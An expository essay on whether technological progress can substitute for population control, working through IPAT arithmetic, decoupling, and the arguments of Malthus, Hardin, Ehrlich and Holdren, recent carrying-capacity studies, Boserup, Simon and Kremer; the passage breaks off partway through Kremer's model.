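# Whether technological progress can substitute for population control as resource use per person rises

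## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Ecologists, economists and demographers have long debated whether better technology can make up for growth in population and consumption. The debate took its modern form around 1970, when population was growing very fast and there were new worries about pollution and scarce resources. Some writers hold that technology can keep total resource use within bounds while people become more numerous and richer. Others hold that societies must limit the number of people as well, or instead. *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals* (Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett, 2021) puts world population at about 2.5 billion in 1950 and just over 7.7 billion in 2019. Average income rose over the same years from about 3,300 dollars to nearly 16,000, at 2011 prices, so world output grew more than fourteenfold.

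Technology substitutes for population control if total resource use, or total damage, stays within some limit while governments leave population alone and each person consumes more. Consuming more could mean using more of a resource or using more goods and services. If each person uses more copper every year and the population does not fall, total copper use rises whatever anyone invents, and technology can help only by raising the limit, for instance by opening up poorer ores. The more hopeful reading is that people consume more goods and services while technology cuts the copper that goes into each. Leaving population alone means having no policy about it. Population may still stop growing by itself, and technology would then have less to make up for.

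"Population control" has meant very different things. In 1967 the sociologist Kingsley Davis complained in the journal *Science* that governments were using the phrase for programmes that handed out contraceptives. Davis argued that the phrase strictly meant deliberate influence over everything about a population, including its age structure and where it lives. The programmes dealt only with births, and they let couples decide how many children to have. Couples who want four children and have exactly four have planned their families successfully, but the population still grows. South Korea's target at the time was growth of 1.2 per cent a year, which doubles a population in less than 60 years. At the other extreme, Davis noted, India's health minister hoped to make sterilisation compulsory for people who already had a certain number of children. Measures such as cutting state support for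 child-rearing fall between the two.

"Population control" here covers any deliberate policy to lower births or the size of the population, from voluntary family planning to coercion. *Climate change and population*, a 2024 review by demographers, describes how the ecologists Garrett Hardin and Paul Ehrlich argued for drastic measures, but the review itself emphasizes free choice and human rights. It is much easier to show that technology makes coercion unnecessary than that it makes contraceptives unnecessary, since people want contraceptives for reasons unrelated to resource use.

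### Stocks, flows and sinks

The way to stay within a resource limit depends on the kind of limit. Ores and fossil fuels are stocks, which run down as people use them. Holding use flat only sets the date at which a fixed stock runs out. A stock equal to fifty years of present use lasts for ever only if use falls by 2 per cent every year, since each year's use is then 0.98 of the year before and the series 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² and so on adds up to 50. Problems can also begin well before a stock runs out. In *Impact of Population Growth* (1971), Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren argued that people take the richest and nearest deposits first, so each later tonne takes more energy to obtain and does more damage. They applied this argument to minerals, fuels and fisheries alike.

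Fresh water, soil and fish renew themselves, so the limit is on how much people can take each year. Dasgupta and colleagues write the rule as dS/dt = G(S) − R, where S is the stock of living nature, G(S) is what it regenerates in a year and R is what people take. If R equals G, people can keep taking the same amount indefinitely. If R is larger, S shrinks, and once S is small enough G shrinks with it, so a catch that was safe when fish were plentiful becomes ruinous. A renewable resource can also run out like a finite one, as groundwater does when farmers pump it out much faster than rain refills it.

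Sinks are the places that take up waste, such as lakes and the atmosphere. Some sinks clean themselves and behave like flows, as a lake does when it breaks down a certain amount of sewage every year. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that the atmosphere behaves more like a limited stock of storage space, which each year's emissions fill further. Holding emissions steady does not stop this buildup, so they have to fall to near zero.

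That last requirement is hard to meet, but if technology can meet it, population no longer affects emissions, because any number of people times zero emissions per person is zero. Engström and Kolk (2024), in *Projecting environmental impacts with varying population, affluence and technology using IPAT*, find that the technological change assumed in many climate forecasts makes population and income fairly irrelevant to warming. They expect both to keep mattering for land use, since nobody forecasts food that needs no land. The climate result depends on the assumed technology, so if that technology arrives late, population matters during the delay.

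### The IPAT identity

The standard tool for this kind of reasoning is the identity

I = P × A × T

where I is environmental impact, P is population, A is affluence (output or consumption per person) and T is impact per unit of output. Holdren (2018), in *A Brief History of “IPAT”*, dates its first appearance to a critique that Holdren and Ehrlich circulated in late 1971, during their quarrel with the biologist Barry Commoner over how much of the blame belonged to technology. Chertow (2000), in *The IPAT Equation and Its Variants*, follows its later career. Environmentalists at first used it to find the most damaging factor, and over thirty years many of them came to accept technology as part of the remedy.

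T stands for "technology", but Ward, Sutton and colleagues (2016), in *Is Decoupling GDP Growth from Environmental Impact Possible?*, point out that it is more exactly the intensity of one resource or pollutant. For energy, I is in joules and T in joules per dollar. For materials, I is in kilograms and T in kilograms per dollar. A country therefore has a separate T for each resource or pollutant, and one may fall while another rises.

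Since the factors multiply, their growth rates very nearly add. If population grows at a rate p, affluence at a and intensity at t, then impact grows at a rate i given by

1 + i = (1 + p)(1 + a)(1 + t), or roughly i = p + a + t.

Emissions data fit the formula. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, broke down the growth of carbon dioxide emissions from energy between 1970 and 2004. Population grew by 1.6 per cent a year and income per person by 1.8 per cent, while energy per unit of output fell by 1.2 per cent a year and carbon per unit of energy by 0.2 per cent. Together these rates imply that emissions grew by 2.0 per cent a year. The measured growth was 1.9 per cent, and the difference is due to rounding. Technology in this broad sense improved by about 1.4 per cent a year, while output grew by about 3.4 per cent.

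Suppose, in round numbers, that population grows by 1 per cent a year in future and income per person by 2 per cent. Output is then multiplied by 1.01 × 1.02 = 1.0302 each year, a rise of just over 3 per cent. To hold resource use flat, intensity (resource use per unit of output) must fall by about 2.9 per cent a year, a factor of 1/1.0302. To halve resource use in 50 years, which means cutting it by about 1.4 per cent a year, intensity must fall by about 4.3 per cent a year. If population is constant, output grows by only 2 per cent a year and both required falls are smaller.

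| Goal for total resource use | Yearly fall in intensity, population growing 1% | Yearly fall in intensity, population constant |
|---|---|---|
| Hold it flat | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Halve it in 50 years | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Cut it 2% a year for ever (a stock worth 50 years of present use) | 4.9% | 3.9% |

Income per person grows by 2 per cent a year throughout. Across any row, each extra percentage point of population growth requires roughly one more point of intensity decline every year, which technology must supply if it is to substitute for population control. The columns show a point that advocates of population control tend to overlook. Even with no population growth, technology must still deliver most of the intensity decline in this example, because income growth is the larger term.

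A percentage point of population growth compounds over time. After 50 years, the growing population in the example is 1.64 times its original size and total output is 4.4 times its original level. Keeping total resource use flat then means producing each unit of output with 23 per cent of the original resources, compared with 37 per cent if the population is constant.

### Relative and absolute decoupling

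Economists say that growth has decoupled from a resource when output grows faster than use of the resource. The 2020 paper *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth* makes the usual distinction between relative decoupling, in which resource use still grows but more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling, in which resource use falls while output grows. Absolute decoupling requires efficiency (output per unit of resource, the inverse of intensity) to grow faster than output. Ward and colleagues also count flat resource use as absolute decoupling, so writers can mean different things by the term.

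In the example, output grows by 3 per cent a year. If resource intensity declines by 2 per cent a year, resource use still grows by about 1 per cent, which is relative decoupling. Absolute decoupling, in which resource use falls, requires intensity to decline by more than 2.9 per cent a year, so a decline of 4.3 per cent achieves it. With constant population the threshold drops to 2.0 per cent, and a 2 per cent decline holds resource use flat.

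Much of the statistical work on decoupling uses per-person figures, which hide this effect. *Development and Dematerialization*, an international study of material use, defines decoupling this way and warns that the definition leaves out population growth. If intensity in the example falls by 2.5 per cent a year, resource use per person falls by about half a per cent a year, which counts as absolute decoupling on the per-person definition. Total use still rises by about 0.4 per cent a year, and resource depletion and atmospheric pollution depend on total use, not use per person.

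How long intensity must keep falling matters as much as how fast it falls. Ward and colleagues calculate that if output grows at 3 per cent a year, intensity has to fall twentyfold in a century to keep resource use flat, and must go on falling after that. They think this is impossible for land, water, materials and energy, because plants can turn only so much sunlight into food and every process has some minimum requirement. Their model therefore lets intensity fall towards a floor above zero. If the floor is a quarter of today's level, output growing at 3 per cent quadruples in about 47 years, and resource use is above its starting level from then on, however quickly intensity fell. With constant population and 2 per cent growth, the same point arrives after about 70 years. On these assumptions, stopping population growth delays this point by 23 years, after which income growth alone pushes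 resource use above its starting level. The result depends on the floor, and the arithmetic cannot settle whether one exists or how far below present practice it lies.

All these sums start from a world whose present resource use is tolerable, but Dasgupta and colleagues think it is already over the limit. They take an estimate that human demand on the biosphere in 2019 was 1.7 times what the biosphere regenerates, and calculate how fast efficiency would have to rise to close the gap by 2030. The ratio has to fall by 5.4 per cent a year while output grows by 3.4 per cent and nature's capacity to regenerate shrinks by 1.2 per cent. Efficiency must therefore rise by 10 per cent a year, against the 3.5 per cent that they estimate for 1992 to 2014. Even if world output stopped growing and the loss of nature almost stopped, efficiency would still have to rise by 5.5 per cent a year.

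They call these estimates crude, since the method reduces every ecosystem on Earth to one number. The result also depends heavily on the deadline. If the world had fifty years instead of ten to close the same gap, and their other assumptions stayed the same, the formula would give about 5.7 per cent a year. That is still well above the historical rate, but much less extreme than 10 per cent.

### Why an identity shows no causes

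I = P × A × T is true by definition, because T is calculated by dividing impact by output. Anything that changes that ratio therefore counts as technology, including a shift in what people buy. In Engström and Kolk's figures, world cropland grew by about 16 per cent between the early 1960s and the mid-2000s while output grew fivefold, so cropland per dollar fell by 3.2 per cent a year. Part of that fall came from better farming, and part arose because people do not eat twice as much when their income doubles. If land use depends on the number of people and hardly on income, slower population growth would spare land and slower income growth would spare little, although the identity gives the two factors equal weight. Waggoner and Ausubel (2002), in *A framework for sustainability science*, tried to address this by splitting T into the amount of a good that people buy per dollar of income,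 which consumers can change, and the impact of making each unit of the good, which producers can change.

The identity also does not give a unique way to divide an increase among its factors. Ehrlich and Holdren noted that energy use in the United States rose by 140 per cent between 1940 and 1969 while population rose by 53 per cent, and they concluded that population growth explained 38 per cent of the increase, which is 53 divided by 140. By the same method, energy use per person, which rose by about 57 per cent, explains 41 per cent, and the remaining fifth comes from the two factors growing together. A calculation with logarithms divides this joint part between the two factors and puts population's contribution at 49 per cent. These figures are all arithmetically correct, but none is an estimate of what energy use would have been if fewer Americans had been born.

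The answer depends on how population (P), affluence (A) and technology (T, the impact per unit of consumption) affect one another. Ehrlich and Holdren thought that population growth raises each person's impact, since more people have to turn to worse land and poorer ores; they wrote I = P × F(P), where F, the impact per person, depends on population. Engström and Kolk point to Ester Boserup, the economist who argued in 1965 that population pressure pushes farmers to adopt better methods, which would make T fall as P rises. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that people are producers as well as consumers, so A depends on P, and that educating women and offering them family planning tends to lower later population and raise later income. Efficiency can affect affluence too, since cheaper energy or metal may lead people to use more of it, which is called the rebound effect. Holdren says the original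 critique treated P, A and T as independent only because this was the simplest assumption and the one most favorable to Commoner.

These links determine whether the one-for-one exchange rate holds. If slower population growth makes each remaining person richer, higher consumption offsets some of the saving. If it lets people avoid mining the worst ores, the saving is larger than a point. Studies that estimate the relation statistically give some support to the one-for-one rule. In the literature that Engström and Kolk review, the median estimate is that a 1 per cent larger population is associated with 1.12 per cent more greenhouse gas emissions, while 1 per cent more income is associated with 0.58 per cent more. But the population estimates run from 0.26 to 2.75, a range too wide to rely on heavily, and a correlation across countries is weak evidence of what a policy would do.

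Ehrlich and Holdren hold that population control is "necessary but not alone sufficient", and some ecologists have agreed ever since. Some economists disagree, arguing that people, prices and invention enlarge the supply of resources, so a larger population need not be poorer. Others think population is not the main cause. Commoner blamed the choice of technology, while Wiedmann, Lenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Scientists’ warning on affluence*, blame the consumption of the affluent, which they say has grown faster than technology has improved for more than half a century. The parties disagree about whether efficiency gains lead to extra demand, and whether resource use has ever fallen lastingly alongside growth. They also disagree about how far capital and knowledge can replace minerals, and whether population will stop growing without a policy to stop it. Some who are relaxed about the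 next hundred years still doubt that growth of any kind can continue for thousands.

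## The case that population must be limited

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus gave the argument its classic form in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). Malthus reasoned that an unchecked population doubles about every 25 years, as that of the United States had done, while farmers might at best add an amount equal to the present harvest in the same time. Population then grows as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and food as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and after 225 years they reach 512 and 10. Population cannot outgrow its food supply for long, so something must lower births or raise deaths. Malthus called late marriage and similar restraint "preventive" checks, and famine, disease and war "positive" ones.

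Malthus's 225 years ended in 2023. World population had by then grown from just under 1 billion to about 8 billion, which is less than the tenfold rise in food that he allowed, so population growth does not refute his essay. The growth in harvests is stronger evidence against it. According to the Earth Policy Institute, an environmental research group, farmers raised world grain output from 631 million tons in 1950 to 1,835 million in 2000. That was nearly double the gain of the previous 11,000 years, so food did not grow in equal steps. Grain per person rose by about a fifth over those 50 years. Malthus also expected better-fed people to raise more children, but birth rates fell first in the countries where people ate best.

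The institute itself holds that population growth cancelled most of the progress, since 1.1 billion of the world's 6.1 billion people were still undernourished. The harvest of 2000 would have provided more than twice as much grain per person if the population had still been 2.5 billion, as it was in 1950. But a world with that many people would have had fewer farmers and much less reason to grow so much.

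### Hardin's claim that there is no technical solution

In "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in December 1968, Garrett Hardin defined a technical solution as one that needs a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, and little or no change in people's values or morals. Some problems have no technical solution, such as how to win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who plays perfectly. Hardin put population in the same class.

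Part of the argument is almost purely logical. A finite world can support only a finite population, so growth must eventually stop, even with unlimited energy. People need some calories to stay alive and more for work, play and everything else, so the population could be largest only if everyone had just enough to survive. A society therefore has to choose between more people and better lives, whatever technology it has.

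The rest of Hardin's argument concerns incentives. On a common pasture, each herdsman keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone adds animals until the pasture fails. Hardin thought parents in a welfare state were in the same position, because others share the cost of their children. He also thought appeals to conscience would fail, because people who responded would leave fewer descendants than those who ignored them. He concluded that societies needed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", so by population control he meant compulsory limits on births, adopted with majority consent.

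The argument that population growth must eventually stop is hard to fault over a long enough period. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) illustrates this with the growth rate of the time, at which the population doubled every 37 years. After 900 years at that rate, there would be about a hundred people on every square yard of the Earth's surface, oceans included. Filling Venus, Mercury, Mars and the larger moons to the same density as the Earth would make room for only about 50 more years of growth. This shows that growth must stop one day, but not that the limit is near or that governments must be the ones to stop it.

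Hardin's second step depends on a further empirical claim, that people who are free to choose will have more children than the world can support. Fertility in most rich countries has since fallen below replacement, about 2.1 births per woman, without compulsion. Modern contraception is also a technique of the natural sciences. Hardin's argument works against inventions that only enlarge the supply of food or energy, but it is much weaker against those, like contraception, that let people have the smaller families they already want.

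This conclusion was close to a consensus at the time. In *World Population* (1970), the demographer Samuel Preston told an audience of fisheries scientists that little disagreement remained about how undesirable the current population growth rate was.

### Scale, lead time and cost

A long-run limit gives no reason for urgency if technology can keep raising it. Ehrlich and Holdren addressed that possibility in "Population and Panaceas", published in *BioScience* in 1969. They examined optimists' proposals to farm new land, raise yields, catch more fish at sea, irrigate with desalinated water, and generate cheap nuclear power. They accepted that these could work but argued that, without population control, all of them would arrive too late, cost too much, or be too small to keep up with growth.

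The argument was persuasive at a time when the world was adding some 70 million people a year. An irrigation scheme that took ten years to build would have to feed the roughly 700 million people added in the meantime before it improved anyone's diet. Even with cheap electricity, watering a desert would require building desalting plants and pumping the water inland.

In their 1971 article Ehrlich and Holdren organised the whole case around five propositions, which they called theorems:

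1. Population growth harms the environment more than in proportion to the number of people added.
2. Societies must deal with population, resource use and environmental damage together and worldwide, so population control is necessary but not sufficient.
3. Population density is a poor measure of population pressure, and moving people elsewhere is no remedy.
4. "Environment" includes slums, crowding and the conditions for epidemics as well as wild nature.
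5. Solutions that work in theory are often impractical, and sometimes they are not solutions.

Ehrlich and Holdren's argument against relying on technology depends mostly on the disproportion in theorem 1. If a lake can take only so much sewage and the number of people around it doubles, each person's effluent must be halved. In a large treatment plant of the time, ordinary treatment cost about 8 cents per thousand gallons, and the more advanced processes that removed what was left cost two to four times as much. If halving the effluent doubles the cost per person, twice as many people pay four times as much in total, and they thought an eightfold rise quite possible. Thresholds make matters worse, because a lake may absorb the raw sewage of 500 people indefinitely but fail with 505.

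This mechanism is real, but how far it holds in general has to be measured. The median estimate in the literature that Engström and Kolk review is 1.12 per cent more greenhouse gas for 1 per cent more people. At that rate, doubling the population multiplies emissions by about 2.2, only slightly more than double. The sewage example also holds technology fixed, so a cleaner lake always requires a more expensive existing process, whereas over several decades engineers develop new processes.

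Theorem 3 rests on rejecting what Ehrlich and Holdren called "the Netherlands fallacy". A commentator had argued that the United States could not be crowded, because the Netherlands had 18 times its population density. Ehrlich and Holdren replied that the Dutch imported 63 per cent of their cereals, all their cotton and iron ore, and much of their energy, so they depended on land and mines in other countries. A claim that a rich country has cut its resource use can still have the same flaw, because the mining may have moved abroad.

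Under theorem 5 they added that technical fixes tend to shift damage. The first smog-control devices on cars cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but raised emissions of nitrogen oxides. They expected electric cars to move pollution from the roads to the power stations. Later catalytic converters cut all three pollutants, which weakens the smog example, and the objection to electric cars depends on how dirty the power stations are. But they were right that some impact remains after every improvement and must be multiplied by the number of people. In 1974 Holdren and Ehrlich concluded more generally that when factors multiply, none of them "can be considered unimportant".

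Ehrlich and Holdren also answered an objection that critics still raise. Population responds slowly to any policy, because today's children will have children of their own, so critics say the effort is better spent elsewhere. Ehrlich and Holdren called this "curious logic" and argued that the slowest factor should be tackled first, since delay would only make harsh measures more tempting later. Kuruc (2026), in *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that emissions need action now, that a smaller population arrives generations too late to help, and that a smaller economy must spend a larger share of its income on fixed costs such as carbon capture. Both can be right, because slower population growth does little to meet a 2050 emissions target but a good deal to ease pressure on land that will last for centuries.

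### The famines that Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* opened, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He expected at least three and a half million to starve in 1968 alone. He called for population control at home through incentives and penalties, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and for pressure on other countries to follow.

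In the 1971 revised edition of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich changed the predicted dates of the famines to "the 1970s and 1980s" and raised the minimum death toll to ten million for each year of the 1970s. He granted that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice, might provide "a decade or two" of extra time. He kept the 1968 statement that the next nine years would probably show the outcome.

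Famines did occur, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, and they killed a few million people over the decade. Ehrlich could fairly answer that starving people usually die of some disease that hunger has left them too weak to resist, and a count that includes such deaths is much larger. The forecast of a rising death rate does not depend on how anyone counts, and it was wrong. The clearest witness is a 2026 study of which Ehrlich was a co-author, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues' *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*: life expectancy at birth has risen throughout the period since the early 1960s. (Ehrlich also lost a bet on metal prices to the economist Julian Simon in 1990.)

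Defenders reply that the predicted dates were too early but the argument stands. Ehrlich and Harte (2015) counted over 800 million malnourished people and perhaps another 2 billion short of essential nutrients. In 1971 Ehrlich had estimated that half of humanity or more was undernourished or malnourished, and half would be about 1.8 billion people. If the two counts are roughly comparable, the number of badly fed people has risen while their share of the population has fallen. People who care about the total have some reason to say that the problem grew. But Ehrlich had forecast a different problem, in which food would fall further behind population every year until the death rate rose.

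A better defence is that people produced the extra food by using up resources that later generations will need. Undark's *Ted Nordhaus Is Wrong*, an essay criticising the environmental writer, grants that carrying capacity is not fixed but holds that people have raised it only temporarily in this way. Ehrlich and Holdren said much the same about groundwater and fertiliser. This could be true, but it means past success can't count as evidence against the claim, because any good harvest can be explained as borrowing from the future. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to name the resources that are running down and say when this will reduce output.

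Moving the date also does not fix the weakest part of the book, Ehrlich's claim that food would run short "in spite of any crash programs". He meant that technology could not substitute for population control over the following decade or two, but over that period it could. He also wrote in 1971 that there was "no sign" of most poor countries going through the demographic transition, the shift from high to low death and birth rates. He thought growth would end either through a "birth rate solution", in which people deliberately have fewer children, or through a "death rate solution" of war, famine and pestilence. The world growth rate had already peaked in 1962–63, and it has declined since then because birth rates fell.

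### How many people the Earth can support

Newer versions of the case rely less on famine and more on carrying capacity, the population that an environment can support indefinitely. For humans, this depends on the level of consumption and the technology assumed, so estimates vary. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a review of 51 studies containing 94 estimates, with a median of 7.7 billion. The estimates range from 650 million, with little technology and scarce water, to 288 billion, with the best future technology everywhere. Tucker (2020), in *We know how many people the earth can support*, gives a most optimistic figure of 3 billion people living modern industrial lives.

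Bradshaw and colleagues tried to get round these assumptions by using population records alone. For each year they calculated the growth rate r = ln(N₂/N₁), where N₁ and N₂ are the world population in that year and the next, and they plotted it against population. They then fitted a straight line, which ecologists call the Ricker logistic model:

r = a + bN

If b is positive, growth is faster when the population is larger. If b is negative, growth slows as the population rises and stops when N = −a/b.

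From 1800 to 1949 the growth rate rose as population grew, which they attribute to more people, better technology and fossil fuels reinforcing one another. The 1950s show no clear relation. From 1962 the growth rate falls as population grows, and population statistically accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the growth rate. The fitted line gives a growth rate of about 0.0285 at zero population and drops by about 0.0024 for every additional billion people, so it reaches zero at about 12 billion. Their range for that point is 11.7 to 12.4 billion, and they expect the world to reach it between 2067 and 2076.

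That date does not follow from the equation. Growth of this kind slows as it nears its maximum. Starting from 8.1 billion people in 2023, the fitted line gives between 10 and 11 billion in 2070 and reaches 12 billion well into the next century. The world would reach 12 billion by the 2070s only if it kept adding about 80 million people every year. The United Nations' medium projection peaks at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, close to the equation's result for those years.

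They put the sustainable population at about 2.5 billion, not twelve billion, and reach that figure by two routes. In one, they convert the highest growth rate of the 1800–1949 phase, 1.1 per cent in 1929–30, into a population of 2.47 billion. The choice is odd because about 2 billion people were alive in 1930, and the highest growth rate on record came in 1962–63, when there were about 3.2 billion. More importantly, a population's growth rate does not measure what its environment can regenerate.

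The other way to estimate carrying capacity uses the ecological footprint, from which Dasgupta and colleagues took their figure of 1.7 Earths. Bradshaw and colleagues set a target of 0.5 Earths. By that measure, today's population is 3.4 times too large (1.7 ÷ 0.5), and the limit is 2.35 billion people rather than 8 billion. With a target of one Earth, the limit is 4.7 billion. Both limits assume today's consumption and technology. If technology halved each person's footprint, the one-Earth limit would rise to 9.4 billion, more than the current population. These estimates show how far present methods overshoot, but not whether better methods could close the gap, which is the point in dispute.

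According to Flinders University's press release, *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point*, the study was supported by an Australian children's research institute and by Population Matters, a charity that campaigns on population. Population Matters also supports the journal that printed Tucker's estimate. One of the study's co-authors, Mathis Wackernagel, belongs to the Global Footprint Network, which works on footprint accounts. These ties don't make the calculations wrong, but they are a reason to look hardest at the steps where the researchers had a free choice, such as the target of 0.5 Earths.

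### Scarcity or smaller families by choice

The ecologist Phillip Haubrock published a critical comment in the same journal in 2026. Ehrlich's co-authors replied in July, after his death. Their *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’* addresses seven objections.

The most important objection is Haubrock's. He argued that the demographic transition would have slowed growth after the 1960s anyway, so the slowdown doesn't show that a limit was exceeded. Bradshaw and colleagues replied that the transition describes the change without identifying its cause. By 1991 fertility had fallen to about 1.8 births per woman in the Indian state of Kerala, where incomes were modest, while in Saudi Arabia, where incomes were much higher, it averaged about 5.8 between 1980 and 2000. They deny having argued that people must have exceeded the limit because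 growth slowed. They hold that an abrupt and lasting change of slope needs explaining, and that crowding can affect births through the cost of raising children or through people's perceptions, even without famine.

Kerala fits their argument poorly, because they attribute its low fertility to schooling, public health services and the position of women, none of which is a shortage. In their regional results, the poorest regions entered the phase of slowing growth last, sub-Saharan Africa only in 2010, and growth has fallen faster in wealthier regions. If scarcity were the cause, one would expect the opposite order, along with rising death rates. Crowding may still play some part, since an earlier study they cite found a strong relation between a country's fertility and its number of people per unit of arable land. But if the feedback includes every way modern life leads people to want fewer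 children, the slope is not evidence that resources are short.

Bradshaw and colleagues also think it significant that the relation is nearly a straight line, which the theory of the demographic transition does not predict. This is weak evidence because world population has grown fairly steadily since 1962, by about 80 million people a year on average. Plotting the growth rate against population is therefore almost the same as plotting it against time, and any gradual fall in the rate would produce a similar line.

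Haubrock's second objection was that a fixed line does not suit a human population whose circumstances keep changing. The authors replied that the line only summarises the net relation, which new technology or a changed climate could break, so 12 billion is an extrapolation and not a limit. Another objection was that world population is a poor stand-in for density. They replied that many countries lack reliable local counts, that trade exposes nearly every country to global shortages, and that the separate regional lines add up to a similar maximum, between 10.9 and 14.9 billion. They conceded more on the correlations with temperature, footprint and emissions. Because series that all rise together can correlate without being connected, they now describe those results as corroboration and not as causal proof.

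They also agreed that no sustainable number is free of value judgements, but added that at present consumption the world is far above any target below one Earth. They answered the charge of putting population ahead of institutions and technology by citing a count of modelling research, which found 13,869 records centred on technology and 1,369 of a kind that includes population explicitly. The count is evidence of what researchers like to study and has no bearing on which factor matters more. Haubrock's last objection was that the title overstates the evidence, and they answered that the title refers to a sustainable level, not a physical ceiling. On that reading, the title rests mainly on the footprint calculation, and two centuries of population records add little support.

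### A target of 4 billion

Keegan (2026), in *Gently easing population to 4 billion by 2200 would help people and nature*, turns estimates of this kind into a goal. In the full study, published in *Sustainable Development*, Keegan and colleagues plotted eight measures of resource use and damage from 1970 to 2020 against world population instead of time. According to *A world of 4 billion*, Nater's (2026) summary for the campaign group Population Connection, population size had a larger effect than consumption per person on six measures: biodiversity loss, carbon dioxide emissions, energy use, ecological footprint, fresh water and pesticides. The exceptions were mineral extraction and plastics production. Footprint and freshwater use per person have both fallen since 1970, so population growth accounts for the whole rise in those totals.

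The researchers then extended the fitted curves and found that carbon dioxide emissions would nearly double with 11.4 billion people in 2100. Only one scenario showed recovery by 2100. It has 6.9 billion people in 2100 and 4.1 billion in 2200, and it assumes that governments meet the United Nations' goals for family planning and girls' schooling by 2030. The proposed population control is entirely voluntary. According to Nater, 259 million women want to avoid pregnancy but do not use modern contraception.

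Haubrock's point about shared trends applies to these curves too, because population rose every year from 1970 to 2020 and so did most of the measures. The curves also don't account for new technology. Using them to estimate the damage from 4 billion people in 2200 assumes that the world would pollute about as much then as it did in the mid-1970s, when the population was last that size.

If worldwide use of land, fresh water and materials fell for several decades while population and incomes rose, technology would be offsetting that growth, which Ehrlich and Holdren held it could not do alone. A fall only in rich countries would not be enough, since imports can shift their resource use abroad. The demographic claim is easier to check. If world population peaks near 10 billion while life expectancy keeps rising, growth will have stopped well short of the 12 billion that Bradshaw and colleagues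 projected, and scarcity will not have stopped it. A peak reached without any policy would not refute the ecological argument, but it would remove much of the reason for population control. Rising death rates in countries that can neither grow nor buy enough food would support the case for limiting population.

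## The case that people and technology enlarge the supply of resources

Ehrlich and Hardin thought inventors could stretch the world's resources only a little, slowly and at great expense. Others, especially economists, argue that people create much of the supply. Ore is useful only once someone knows how to smelt it, and a field's yield depends on who farms it and how. If more people also produce more knowledge, population growth helps technology improve, and a policy that limits population may also slow technological progress.

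Ester Boserup made an early version of this argument in 1965. Malthus had taken farming methods as given and asked how many people they could feed. Boserup argued that population growth is usually what makes farmers change their methods. In thinly settled forest, a family clears a plot, burns the trees, grows crops for a year or two and then leaves the land for twenty years or more to recover. If each plot bears crops in two years out of twenty-two, only about 9 per cent of the land is growing food at any time. As the population rises, farmers shorten the rest period until they plant every field every year, which in this example multiplies the area under crops by eleven. The soil no longer recovers by itself, so farmers have to plough, weed, manure and often irrigate.

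Boserup thought that more intensive farming methods usually take more work for each sack of grain, so farmers with plenty of land sensibly ignore them, even if they know about them. Multiplying present yields by the available land therefore can't show how many people a region could feed, since yields may be low only because there are few people to feed. But Boserup's farmers escape hunger partly by working harder, and only if a better method exists for them to adopt. Kremer (1993) argues in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that if need drives people to new methods, they should innovate less as they grow richer, yet over most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

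### Simon's chain from scarcity to abundance

The American economist Julian Simon extended the argument to every resource in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). Suppose that demand for copper outruns the mines, so its price rises. The higher price makes it worthwhile for companies to look for new deposits, dig poorer ore and collect scrap. It also encourages users to manage with less copper or replace it with something else, as telephone companies did when they laid glass fibre instead of copper cable. These responses bring the price down again, and Simon claimed that it usually ends up lower than before the shortage. In a passage that Pooley and Tupy (2018) quote, he wrote that the responses "leave us better off than before the problem arose".

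Ordinary supply and demand implies only that copper will become less expensive than it would have been without the search, so it could still cost more than it did before the shortage. Simon expected the price to fall below its earlier level because knowledge outlasts the shortage. Once engineers have learned to make glass fibre or to extract metal from poor ore, they can keep using those methods after the price drops. Simon accepted that extra people cause problems in the short run, but he thought that the same people, given time, would find solutions whose benefits exceeded the harm.

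Simon went further and denied that natural resources are finite in any meaningful economic sense. People want copper because it carries current or water, and the supply of materials that can do so cannot be counted because it includes some that nobody has invented yet. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that divide known copper by yearly use to predict when it will run out, but it does not show that growth can continue forever. Simon sometimes suggested that people would learn to make copper from other metals, or would feed a population that kept growing for thousands of years, but Sabin (2013), in *Betting the Future of the Planet*, notes that he never explained credibly how. Ehrlich's calculation that continued growth would put a hundred people on every square yard after 900 years is a strong objection to the idea that growth could last for thousands.

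### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Simon described a mechanism and gave examples. Michael Kremer, then an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the part about people and knowledge into a model that could be tested against historical data. The model starts from the fact that ideas are what economists call nonrival. If one person eats a loaf, nobody else can, but any number of people can use the same calendar or plough design. Inventing either takes the same work however many people use it.

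Kremer then makes three assumptions. In his notation A stands for the level of technology, not for the affluence of the IPAT identity.

1. **Land is fixed.** Output is Y = A × p^α, where p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of people less than doubles output, so income per person, A × p^(α−1), falls as people crowd onto the land.
2. **Technology sets the population.** When income per person is above some level ȳ, population grows, and when it is below, population shrinks. Population therefore settles where income equals ȳ, at p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). Better technology brings more people and leaves them no richer.
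3. **People produce ideas.** Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person.

By the second assumption, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If land's share of output, 1−α, is a third, a technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people. Putting in the third assumption gives

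growth rate of population = [g/(1−α)] × p.

Twice as many people grow in number twice as fast. This is much faster than exponential growth, in which the rate stays the same.

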